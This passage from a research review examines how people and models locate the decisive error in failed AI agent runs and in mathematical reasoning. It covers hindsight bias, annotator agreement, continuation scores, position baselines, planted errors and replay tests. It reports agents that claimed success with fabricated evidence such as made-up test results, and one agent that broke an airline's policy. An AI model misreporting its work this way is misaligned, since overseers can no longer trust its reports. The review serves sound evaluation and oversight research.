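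The annotators marked step 25. The agent acted on the offer at step 27, the payment failed, and the agent kept trying other ways to pay before handing the traveller over to a human at step 45. The label falls in the middle of the run but before the symptoms. Choosing it required little hindsight, because the policy was in the agent's instructions from the start.

LongRCA Bench and TrajErrBench both include runs on SWE-bench Pro, but the labels on these runs fall a quarter of the way through on average in LongRCA Bench and in the middle or later in TrajErrBench. Both teams asked for the earliest unrepaired error that caused the failure. However, the LongRCA runs come from a team of agents in which one issues instructions, while the TrajErrBench runs come from other models in a different framework. The TrajErrBench annotators also had details of the failing tests and three model drafts. Any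 of these differences could have moved the labels, so the type of task alone does not determine where they fall.

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report that the labels cluster in the early steps for two of their three systems. They attribute this to the planning and delegation that those systems do at the start. But failure seldom becomes inevitable that early, because an agent can usually revise a bad plan. The annotators may have taken "inevitable" to mean "likely for this agent", or they may have felt that the run was doomed because they knew how it ended. The second would be hindsight bias, and it would have made the labels too early.

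Chen and colleagues also plotted the labels in Who&When and found much the same pattern. However, Who&When stores only what each agent wrote, not what it received. They judge that in at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a record. In those cases, an annotator cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or repeated one it had received.

A language model seems to label later steps when it lacks relevant instructions. In 41 of the LongRCA runs, the labelled step was an instruction from one agent to another. When a model could see the relevant retrieved instructions, 40% of its answers came after the human label, and its answers were 24 steps late on average. Without those instructions, 60% came after the human label, and the average was 32 steps late. The sample is small and the result comes from a model rather than people, but it fits the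 idea that readers choose a late step when they cannot see what links it to an earlier one.

Step counts from different datasets are hard to compare. Runs from the hand-built system in Who&When average about 52 steps but only about 29 calls to a language model, because the log splits each choice of the next agent into several entries. A label placed five steps late there may be only two or three decisions late.

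### Three marks in each of 1,184 failed runs

*Failure as a Process* gives the most detail about where labels fall, because it has three marks for each failed run. The runs come from seven language models, each used with three agent frameworks on the same 89 terminal tasks. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that crashed or timed out.

The failed runs had a median of 27 steps. The median decisive error was at step 7, the median lock-in was near step 12, and the median first visible sign, among runs that had one, was near step 16. Annotators therefore usually placed the error well before the run ended and before the environment's output revealed it.

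It would be natural to subtract 7 from 12 and conclude that agents typically have five steps in which to recover. The median gap is actually one step. Three invented runs show how this can happen:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

In the real data, the error and the lock-in fell on the same step in 39.1% of failed runs, while 239 runs, about a fifth, had a gap of more than ten steps. An annotator who confuses the two marks will therefore often still label the right step, but will sometimes miss it by more than ten. Zhao and colleagues state that visible signs emerge around ten steps after the decisive error, but they compare the medians of the two marks, so the typical delay within a run could be shorter or longer.

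Agents usually continued after lock-in, which left annotators many later steps to blame. In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and it continued for a median of 21 steps. In 26%, the agent claimed success using fabricated evidence. Most of these fabrications (84%) began at or after lock-in, so they usually followed the failure rather than caused it. A made-up test result may still be the worst thing an agent does in a run, so an annotator asked to mark the most serious mistake could easily choose it.

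The annotators also recorded why each decisive error happened. They classified 57.9% of the errors as what Zhao and colleagues call epistemic, meaning that the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. This classification requires judging what the agent could have foreseen, so it is more exposed to hindsight bias than a label of where the error occurred. The annotators agreed well on the causes (κ = 0.83), but they all judged them after reading the whole run.

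Sometimes a reader can identify an agent's mistake without knowing how the run ended. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to do so with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The terminal returned an error because it could not find `sudo`. The agent then entered a line that would create the folder without `sudo` and, only if that worked, use `sudo` to add a user group. The terminal returned the same error, and the agent concluded that it had no permission to create the folder. But the terminal would not have tried the second command unless the first had succeeded, so the folder almost certainly existed by then. A reader can work this out from the two commands and the error. The ambiguous empty output in the Git run is weaker evidence.

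Agents responded to at least one error signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. If this is right, paying attention to errors matters a great deal. However, the annotators handled the two kinds of run differently, so they must have known which was which. They might have seen the same small change of approach as a sensible response in a run that passed and as an aimless retry in one that failed. The gap is probably too large for outcome bias to explain all of it, but how much it explains is unknown.

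### A monitor that did not know the outcome

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a reader could recognise lock-in while a run was still in progress. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the first part of a run, without revealing how it ended, and asked whether the run had already passed the lock-in step. The test used 2,659 partial runs, cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

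The monitor flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. When it flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time, and it raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs. It was cautious and mostly recognised failures after they had happened.

The monitor caught 18.2% of the locked-in failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given the main requirements. The improvement was largest for failures where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%. Detection of failures caused by the environment, such as a missing service, rose only from 38% to 42%, presumably because the agent's struggles already revealed those failures.

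The human labels depend on hindsight, mainly because lock-in is defined by what happens later. At step 6 of the Git run, the agent could still have checked its location at step 7. Someone who has read only six steps cannot know that it never will, however carefully they read. People who saw the whole run could therefore place a mark that the monitor could not, and even a perfect monitor would miss many lock-ins.

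The test also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the outcome. The annotators knew the run had failed, could see the later steps and had a draft from a stronger model, while the monitor had none of this. Human engineers might also have recognised more failures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Lock-in labels mark a point that is visible afterwards, and the result is best read as a warning against treating them as evidence that the agent, or a person supervising it, should have noticed the problem then.

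### Giving a model the correct answer

Someone can know that a run failed without knowing the right answer. The 2025 Who&When paper tested how knowing the answer affected GPT-4o's search for the labelled step. GPT-4o searched with and without the correct answer to the question, using three methods: reading the whole run at once, reading one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the run that was more likely to contain the error.

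| Method | Automatically built systems, with answer / without | Hand-built system, with answer / without |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% |

Having the answer improved accuracy at naming the responsible agent in every comparison. For naming the step, accuracy rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it improved in every case. The differences for the hand-built system amount to a single run each, so only the first column is informative. In that column, the answer raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points for two of the methods and barely changed it for the third.

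Chen and colleagues found a more consistent benefit in TraceElephant. In all 15 comparisons (five methods on three systems), the model picked the step that the human had labelled more often when it was given the correct answer or, for coding tasks, the test results. The accuracy of their best method that did not rerun the agent rose from 26.1% to 30.3%.

These gains don't show that the answer makes labels more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators, and a model that has the same information as the annotators should agree with them more often, whether or not they are right. The answer can help a reader notice that an agent copied the wrong date from a website, but it can also make a reasonable search look misguided because the search didn't lead to that answer. Neither team reports whether the answer moved the model's choices earlier or later, which a test for hindsight would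 need to measure.

The comparison also only partly tests the effect of knowing the outcome. When GPT-4o read the whole run at once, it was asked which agent had made an error, so it could infer that something had gone wrong even without the answer. When it read one step at a time, it was told that the conversation was ongoing and asked only whether the latest action contained an error. The answer made the biggest difference in the step-by-step version. That may be because the answer revealed more there, or because it is easy to check a single claim against a known answer.

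### Why early labels do not rule out a bias

The positions of the labels are evidence against the simplest worry, that annotators just mark the last thing that went wrong. People can evidently trace a failure back a long way when asked. When Zhao and colleagues gave annotators separate fields for the decisive error and its first visible sign, they placed the error well before the sign. In LongRCA Bench, 28.4% of labels fall more than 100 steps before the end of the run.

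But someone did ask them to, and a rule that selects the earliest of several candidates produces early labels by itself. Suppose a run contains k errors that an annotator might consider decisive, scattered evenly at random. The earliest will fall, on average, at

1 / (k + 1)

of the way through the run. With one candidate, the average is halfway, and with three it is a quarter of the way, about where the labels for software and terminal tasks fall in LongRCA Bench. Real errors are not scattered evenly, so this is no estimate of how many candidates those runs had. It does mean that an annotator with poor judgement and a habit of marking too many steps as errors could produce the same early average as a careful one.

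The selection of runs may also affect how accurate human labels appear. TrajErrBench dropped 22% of its coding runs because no two annotators agreed, and LongRCA Bench excluded 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Annotators are likely to disagree when the record doesn't connect the visible failure to its origin, and a late label seems most likely in those same runs. Removing them leaves clearer failures, which people probably label more accurately than they would label failures in a developer's ordinary logs.

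High agreement does not remove the concern, because a bias that affects everyone equally has no effect on agreement. Each label can be written as

label = true step + shared bias + individual error.

The difference between two people's labels on the same run is then

label A − label B = individual error A − individual error B.

The true step and the shared bias both cancel when two annotators' labels are compared. If both annotators mark step 23 in the Git run, they agree perfectly and are both 21 steps late. Discussion can increase agreement without reducing the shared bias. The Who&When experts discussed each uncertain case until everyone was persuaded, but all of them knew that the run had failed.

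Hindsight could also have led annotators to place some labels too early, and a guideline to label the earliest cause does not prevent this. Labels in the first quarter of a run may therefore need as much checking as those near the end.

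## What step-by-step marking of written reasoning shows

People were marking the mistakes in models' written mathematics before they labelled agent runs. A language model usually writes out its working, and annotators can check it line by line. PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 such labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), includes a solution in which a model had to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). At step 3 of 16, the model wrote

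200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴.

Both products actually equal 320,000. The later steps follow correctly from the mistake in step 3, and the model answered 320,000 instead of 40,000. The labeller rated the first two steps 0 (correct but no progress) and step 3 −1 (wrong), and left the later steps unlabelled.

Anyone could find this mistake by redoing the multiplication, without knowing the right answer. Labels like these show how well people locate a mistake when they can check each step on its own.

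### Why most schemes stop at the first mistake

The last step of that solution is hard to classify because it correctly multiplies 2⁹ by 5⁴ but reaches the wrong answer, 320,000. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this ambiguity as the reason it asks only for the earliest mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by labelling the whole solution up to each step instead of each step alone. Once the solution up to some step contains a mistake, every longer stretch does too, so the first wrong stretch ends at the first mistake. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, lists several other benchmarks that also target the first mistake.

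The annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) instead classified every step by whether its premise and its conclusion were correct. In their terms, step 3 above is a "deductive failure", a wrong conclusion from a correct premise, and step 16 is a "compounded failure", a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise. These labels show where an error began and where the model passed it on, but annotators have to judge every step.

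Annotators who read forwards and stop at the first mistake never have to choose between an early mistake and a late one. This leaves little room for a recency effect, and a late label usually means that they overlooked an earlier mistake. But the first mistake may not affect the final answer. In one solution labelled for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), a model sorting four words left out "hypochlorite" at step 4 but put it back in its final answer, which was correct. The label is step 4, even though a mistake in a solution that succeeded can't be decisive.

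### What the annotators knew and how well they agreed

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a similar rule for grade-school problems. Their annotators marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The table compares their work with the three projects that followed.

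| Project | Problems | What annotators knew | Agreement | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Full reference solution | 92% on the first wrong step (κ = 0.915) | About 20% of the training data |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Harder mathematics | Final answer, but no solution | – | Labellers who failed a 75% screening test |
| Tyen and colleagues | Sorting, logic, arithmetic and tracking objects | Final answer | α = 0.979–0.998 | – (a majority vote settled disagreements) |
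| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school to Olympiad mathematics | Full reference solution | First three annotators agreed on 66% of the solutions kept | About 30% of solutions |

All four projects told annotators the right answer, so none can show how the labels would have differed without it. Zheng and colleagues at first withheld the reference solutions. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed the labeling and made the labels worse. Zheng and colleagues then provided the solutions to address this, but still required annotators to check each step of the model's work.

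A reference solution can also bias the people who read it. Uesato and colleagues stopped asking annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step after some tried to stay too close to the reference solution, even when the model had started on a different but valid approach.

The high agreement in the table comes from easy material. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous mistakes that people could find without special knowledge. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a mistake, the first three annotators all chose the same step in 66.7% of the grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of those from the hardest set. When the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators. They discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and the figures above exclude those solutions. With the discarded solutions included, the first three agreed on only about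 46% (0.66 × 0.70), including cases where they all found no mistake.

They also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no mistake the annotators could find. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong answer implies a wrong step, but it would be a bad rule for agents, which can fail after a series of sensible decisions.

People agree less about solutions with right answers than about those with wrong ones. When Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge whether all the working was correct in solutions with right answers, the annotators agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while mistakes in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. Kappa is also lower partly because most of these solutions were sound, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. The comparison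 can't show whether seeing a wrong answer helps people find real mistakes or makes them more willing to call something a mistake.

Annotators found many mistakes in solutions with right answers. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with right answers contained a mistake, compared with 51.8% of those in the hardest set. For each task that people labelled, Tyen and colleagues included 45 solutions with right answers among the 300, and warned annotators that these could still contain mistakes.

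Most ProcessBench labels fall early, but the solutions are also short. On the grade-school problems, a large share of the labels fall within the first four steps, and solutions with a mistake average 5.3 steps.

Tyen and colleagues tested their labels by having the model rewrite the marked step and continue. This corrected 23.5% of the sorting problems the model had got wrong, compared with 11.8% when it restarted from a randomly chosen step. On the object-tracking problems, the figures were 43.9% and 20.4%. The labels therefore help in choosing where to restart. The test is better at detecting labels placed too late than labels placed too early, because restarting after a mistake leaves it in place, while restarting before it gives the model another chance to avoid it.

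### Scoring a step by what happens next

Step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to produce them without people. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes an early automatic method. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

score(t) = correct continuations from step t / all continuations from step t.

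Suppose the price of a €40 ticket rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, and a model must work out what three tickets then cost. The right answer is €120. The scores below are invented and use eight continuations per step.

| Step | What the model wrote | Human judgement | Correct continuations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price rises by €10 to €50 | Correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 20% of €50 is €8 | First mistake | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
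| 3 | The new price is €42 | Follows from step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Three tickets cost €126 | Follows from step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 5 | The answer is €126 | Follows from step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) recommends turning the scores into labels by counting a step as wrong only if every continuation from it fails. The paper comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which also built ProcessBench. Under that rule, the first wrong step here is step 4, two steps after the real mistake, which is a signed offset of +0.4. Some continuations from steps 2 and 3 corrected the mistake, so the rule finds the point at which the model stopped recovering, which is closer to the last chance to recover than to the first mistake. The largest drop in the score, from 0.875 to 0.375, is at step 2, where the mistake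 was made.

The rule can also place a label too early. If a continuation from a correct step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is

(1 − p)⁸.

For a hard problem with p = 0.1, this is 43%, so the rule would often mark a correct step as wrong just because the model is bad at finishing the problem.

Other projects compare each score with the one before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies such a method to software testing. People reviewed 450 of its automatic step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. They could see each label as they reviewed it, which may have made them less likely to disagree with it.

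### How continuation scores compare with human labels

Zhang and colleagues trained models on labels from different sources to score steps, then tested how well each model found the first mistakes in ProcessBench. The F1 score in the table combines accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one. The last column gives the share of problems each model got right when it used its scores to choose among eight solutions.

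| Source of the training labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (average F1) | Choosing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, from the Qwen team | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement of the same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

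The model trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, despite having the fewest training examples, but it was no better than the others at choosing answers. A developer who checks only whether labels help select good attempts could therefore miss that the labels mark the wrong steps.

The comparison somewhat favours the human labels because ProcessBench's answer key also consists of human marks on first mistakes. The PRM800K solutions also differ from those behind the other labels. The Qwen team's continuations and the language model's judgements can be compared more directly because both were used to label the same solutions.

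The model trained on the Qwen team's continuations also wrongly flagged a mistake in 59% of the sound solutions to one set of Olympiad problems, compared with 9% of the sound grade-school solutions. This fits the worry that continuations from correct steps fail when problems are hard. But the model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels missed nearly all the mistakes on hard problems and seldom flagged a sound solution, so continuation labels don't always err in the same direction.

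Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only examples where the continuations and a language model's judgement placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements. More recently, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that training a model on automatically generated labels did little to help it locate first mistakes.

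### Why the lowest score often falls on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also checked which step existing scoring models scored lowest. Four of the models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. In a nine-step solution, a step picked at random would be the final one 11% of the time.

The *Math-Shepherd* model learned from continuations, but two of the other three models, both called EurusPRM, learned from labels that covered only whole solutions. The comparison doesn't include a training method for the fourth, Skywork-PRM-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the cause is that developers tune such models to choose good answers, which rewards judging the answer instead of the working.

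Continuation scores would produce this pattern even without such tuning. Once a model has written a wrong answer, no continuation can succeed, so a perfect scorer would give the final step of every wrong solution zero, the lowest possible score. Earlier steps can also score zero, as step 4 does in the ticket example, but if recovery stays possible until the end, only the final step does.

Late labels can therefore arise without hindsight bias, a recency effect or any human involvement. For the same reason, an annotator who looks for the point where an agent's prospects were worst will tend to choose the end of the run.

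Learning from outcomes does not always have this effect. Uesato and colleagues trained a scorer only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet it agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

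### Long reasoning in which the model corrects itself

Newer models often write thousands of words before answering, and they recheck, abandon and redo parts of their work. This reasoning resembles an agent's run more closely because the model may repair its first mistake. For the same reason, a label that marks only the first mistake is less informative.

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) divided 1,236 long solutions into an average of 16 sections each. Human annotators marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful and whether the model reconsidered its work there. The researchers had first selected solutions that were likely to be wrong.

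They report that about 68% of the models' reflections were useless, but they count a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer. If a model sensibly rechecks a doubtful calculation and then fails for another reason, its reflection is still counted as useless. Because the label depends on the outcome, the 68% is a poor measure of how often the models were wrong to reconsider.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) extends step labels past the first mistake by counting a step that repairs an error as correct. People checked the labels, but they saw the right answer and a language model's verdict and explanation for each step. They marked whether the verdict and explanation were reasonable, which is easier than finding the mistake themselves and could hide errors that both they and the model made.

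Annotators can agree on whether a model changed course. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), annotators' counts of backtracking had a rank correlation of 0.91 on 20 examples. On 60 examples, human labels and a language model's labels agreed moderately well on whether any backtracking had occurred (κ = 0.712). But a rank correlation can be high even if one annotator always counts more than another, and it is unclear what counts as backtracking. A model that proposes four approaches in a row might have backtracked four times, once or not at all.

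Deciding whether a model repaired an error is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning, and two people labelled what happened next in 500 cases. Sometimes a model carried on with the correct value without mentioning the planted mistake. Both annotators labelled certain cases in which the model ignored the planted step as bypassing the error, but the project's original instructions to its language-model judge counted them as self-correction. On 419 cases where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them 84.2% of the time under a strict definition of correction, 63.0% under the original instructions and 20.3% under a strict definition of bypassing.

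An agent can bypass an error in the same way. For example, it may fail to change folders, not notice the failure, and later work in the right folder anyway. A guideline that excludes repaired errors has to specify whether this counts as a repair.

In *ARBOR* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged possible reasoning failures from cards that showed a step and its surroundings, and they could answer "undecided". The ARBOR software missed 12 failures that one of the researchers had confirmed. Three of these depended on how the annotator defined the failure. In five more, the model expressed doubt while it was still finishing a thought, and the annotator read that doubt as part of the failure. Better error-finding software would not resolve most of the 12 misses, because they reflect disagreement about what to call a failure.

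### What carries over to agent runs

A reader could have shown that the step in the factor problem was wrong as soon as the model wrote it, but can't check step 2 of the Git run that way because its empty output was ambiguous. High agreement on arithmetic therefore gives little reason to expect high agreement on an agent's decisions.

Annotators can still check some of an agent's steps, such as the miscount in the invoice run or the upgrade offer that broke the airline's policy, much as they would check arithmetic, by comparing them with what the agent had already seen. If hindsight bias affects labels mainly by changing how foreseeable annotators think an outcome was, it should affect labels of these steps less than labels of choices made under real uncertainty.

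*PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for information while answering questions, indirectly supports this distinction. When a frontier model checked another model's step labels, agreement was high for answers (κ = 0.82), moderate for searches (κ = 0.52) and close to chance for reasoning steps (κ = 0.12). The reasoning labels depended on whether a passage added "new useful information", which is a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the steps checked, and both labellers were models, so the figures are weak evidence of how people would differ.

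Stopping at the first mistake is less suitable for labeling agent runs, because a team looking for the decisive error has to keep reading and judge which mistakes lasted.

A mistake shared by every attempt causes a different problem. Tyen and colleagues found that the example they gave the model for arithmetic problems began with an incorrect step, which the model copied into every solution. They removed that step before annotators saw the solutions. Otherwise, a strict first-mistake rule would have put every label on step 1 and hidden the mistakes that differed between solutions. A faulty instruction in an agent's setup could cause the same problem across a whole set of runs.

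Repeated continuation also carries over to agent runs, but it takes more work. A model needs only the text up to a given step to resume a mathematics problem. An agent may have deleted files, sent messages or changed a database by then, so anyone continuing its run must also restore the files, messages and database to their state at that step.

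## Checking a label against position rules and reruns

Restoring an agent's files, messages and databases takes work, so a sensible first check uses only the labels and the length of each run. Marking the last step of every run as the mistake, without reading any of the runs, will still match some of the annotators' labels. If it matches most of them, a model's agreement with the same labels is poor evidence that the model can find mistakes.

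### Rules that read nothing

Naagarajan and Streif, who label an omission at the point where the agent gave up, turned this idea into a standard test. They score three rules against a set of labels: always name the first step, always the middle one, or always the last. To keep a rule from winning by luck, they choose the best one on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half. A method for finding mistakes then gets credit only for its lift:

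lift = share of labels the method matches − share the best position rule matches.

The table gives the best rule's score on several sets of labels, before the split into halves. In the τ-bench runs, agents serve a simulated customer of an airline or a shop.

| Failed runs | Number | Who or what set the labels | Best rule | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama 8B | 110 | A program | Last | 96% |
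| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | A program | Last | 88% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | A program | Last | 67% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | A program | Last | 41% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | A program | Last | 15% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 58 | People | Last | 12% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 126 | People | First | 16% |
| TRAIL, finding information | 113 | People | Middle | 10% |
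| TRAIL, software | 30 | People | Middle | 3% |

Naagarajan and Streif's main result, that "always last" is right 67% to 96% of the time, comes from the first three rows. No annotator produced those labels. Most of the agents in these runs gave up, and the convention is to put the label where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. Many runs were also very short. Fourteen of the 34 airline failures by the smaller Llama model had only one step, so the rule was certain to match. Without those, it matched 16 of 20.

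The rule's low score in the Qwen row is harder to explain. Naagarajan and Streif attribute it to harmful actions, which caused 15 of the 47 failures, but the rule also missed most of the other 32, which have give-up labels. The agent probably often kept talking after the step that the convention counts as giving up.

Later papers have cited the headline figure loosely. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) states that naming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time "on existing suites". The figure is not evidence about human annotators, though a reader could take that phrase to include human labels. Experts labeled the hand-built Who&When system's runs by reading them, and the last step matched 12% of those labels.

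The convention also lowered the scores of models that looked for an earlier cause. In the 32 longer airline runs by the larger Llama model, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label 6 times. Much of another model's low accuracy came from a difference in definitions. When Naagarajan and Streif told that model, Mistral Small, that an omission counts from the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller Llama model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger one's.

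The choice of position rule also matters. On the automatically built Who&When systems, always naming the second step matches 26% of the labels, slightly more than the best method in the original Who&When paper (25.4%). Several later methods do much better, and one reaches 51.6%, so a method can find labelled steps by reading the runs.

A team can test its own labels the same way. If "always last" matches most of them, the agents may have failed at the end, the guideline may assign omissions to the last step, or the annotators may have labeled the symptom instead of the cause. Scoring omissions separately helps distinguish these explanations. Annotators may still have labeled symptoms even if the match is poor. If the agent in the Git run had continued for several steps after the error message, a late label on step 23 would not match "always last", but it would match a rule that always picks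 the first error message.

### How often a decisive step exists

Naagarajan and Streif also counted how many failures contain a decisive step, using their test for irreversible actions, which checks whether the reference solution can still produce the right final database. In a new set of 660 runs, 596 failed, and only 66 of those failures (11.1%) had such a step. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for shop tasks. When they scored the position rules only on failures with a verified step, the best rule matched 44%, against 42.5% for picking a step at random. Random picking does this well because the runs are short. The comparison is a weak test because it covers only 38 failures, but it fits the explanation that the convention had produced the high scores.

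The 11.1% counts only failures with a mistake that nobody could have undone. It leaves out failures where the mistake could have been undone, even if correcting it would have saved the run. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy at step 3 and hands the customer to a colleague at step 8. Correcting the misreading might well have led to success, but the test finds no decisive step because the agent did nothing irreversible.

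The share of failures with an irreversible step varies widely. On the same airline tasks, it ranged from 35.3% for one agent to none of 30 failures for another. In a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 made an irreversible mistake in 87.4% of its failures on telephone-support tasks. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the test was whether the reference repair made the software pass, and 52.4% when the test was whether the repair could still be applied to the changed files. Anyone who reports this share therefore needs to name the agent, the task and the exact test.

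*VERSE* (2026) removes steps from a recorded coding run, replays the rest and checks whether the same tests fail. In 5 of 235 failed runs shortened this way, the tests still failed with none of the agent's edits left. Those runs had no harmful edit to blame, so an annotator who had to name one would have been guessing.

### Clues in the text

Clues other than position can also reveal a label. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs with errors that its makers planted. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took a successful run, injected a controlled error at one step and kept the result only if the run then failed. The correct label is therefore known in advance, so a reader's hindsight can't have influenced it.

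Xu and Gao (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026) found that the wording of planted errors often reveals them. They trained a simple classifier to score each step from its words alone, without the task or any other step. Given only the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of a text game and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another system. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found 59% of the errors in the game. A position rule would not have exposed this problem, because picking the last or next-to-last step was right in only 2 of the 311 game runs.

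The game runs had another flaw. In all but one, the procedure left the steps after the planted error without any written reasoning from the agent. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. Scores for models without that training fell by at most 9 points.

A third collection, AFTraj, mixes 108 planted errors with 55 that agents made by themselves. A classifier reading one step at a time found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Both were right on 50.3% overall, so comparing only their overall scores would miss the large difference in which errors they found.

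Planted errors are still attractive for testing annotators because few other runs come with a known answer, but good performance on them may not carry over to natural errors. It is unclear how much the clues would help people, since the classifier relied heavily on common words such as "already" and "now", which a human reader might not notice.

### Restoring, replacing and continuing

Position rules and word classifiers can show that a set of labels is easy to predict, but checking whether a particular label is right requires an experiment on the run itself. Canale and Soulis built such an experiment with agents that look up orders, issue refunds and send e-mails in the simulated back office of an online shop. A program compares the final records with the correct ones.

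They test a suspected step as follows:

1. Restore the state just before the step by repeating every earlier action, and confirm that each response matches the original exactly.
2. Carry out one replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, five times.
4. Do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

Their score, causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. They delete any free-text reasons in the replacement action so that whoever proposes it cannot use them to advise the agent.

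When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They had chosen failures that usually persisted, with restarts at the first irreversible action succeeding only 3.5% of the time. The chance of a lucky recovery evidently depends on where the restart happens, so the placebo has to use the same step as the correction. The chance also depends on the agents and tasks. Canale and Soulis cite a figure of 6.9% for unguided reruns from *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which also found that asking an agent to reflect on its failed answer gave no advantage over running it again.

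The experiment used 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Thirteen language models read each run, knowing it had failed, and each picked a step and proposed a replacement for it. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. No difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

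Canale and Soulis then made one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, intervene at the last step of every run. Its score fell by 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28), from 45.2 to 28.1. In this environment, the end of a run is usually a worse place for a repair than the step a strong reader would choose. But when models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the agent had left out a single action at the end.

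A model's agreement with the other models was a rough guide to successful repair. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often. No other model had a higher rate of agreement, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth for causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. The true correlation could be higher because the repair ranking is uncertain, but the most popular step may not be the one worth correcting.

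One of the 62 runs shows what a rerun does and does not test. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the only fault in the final records was a missing or incomplete email to the customer.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
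| 42 | Issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected e-mail | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

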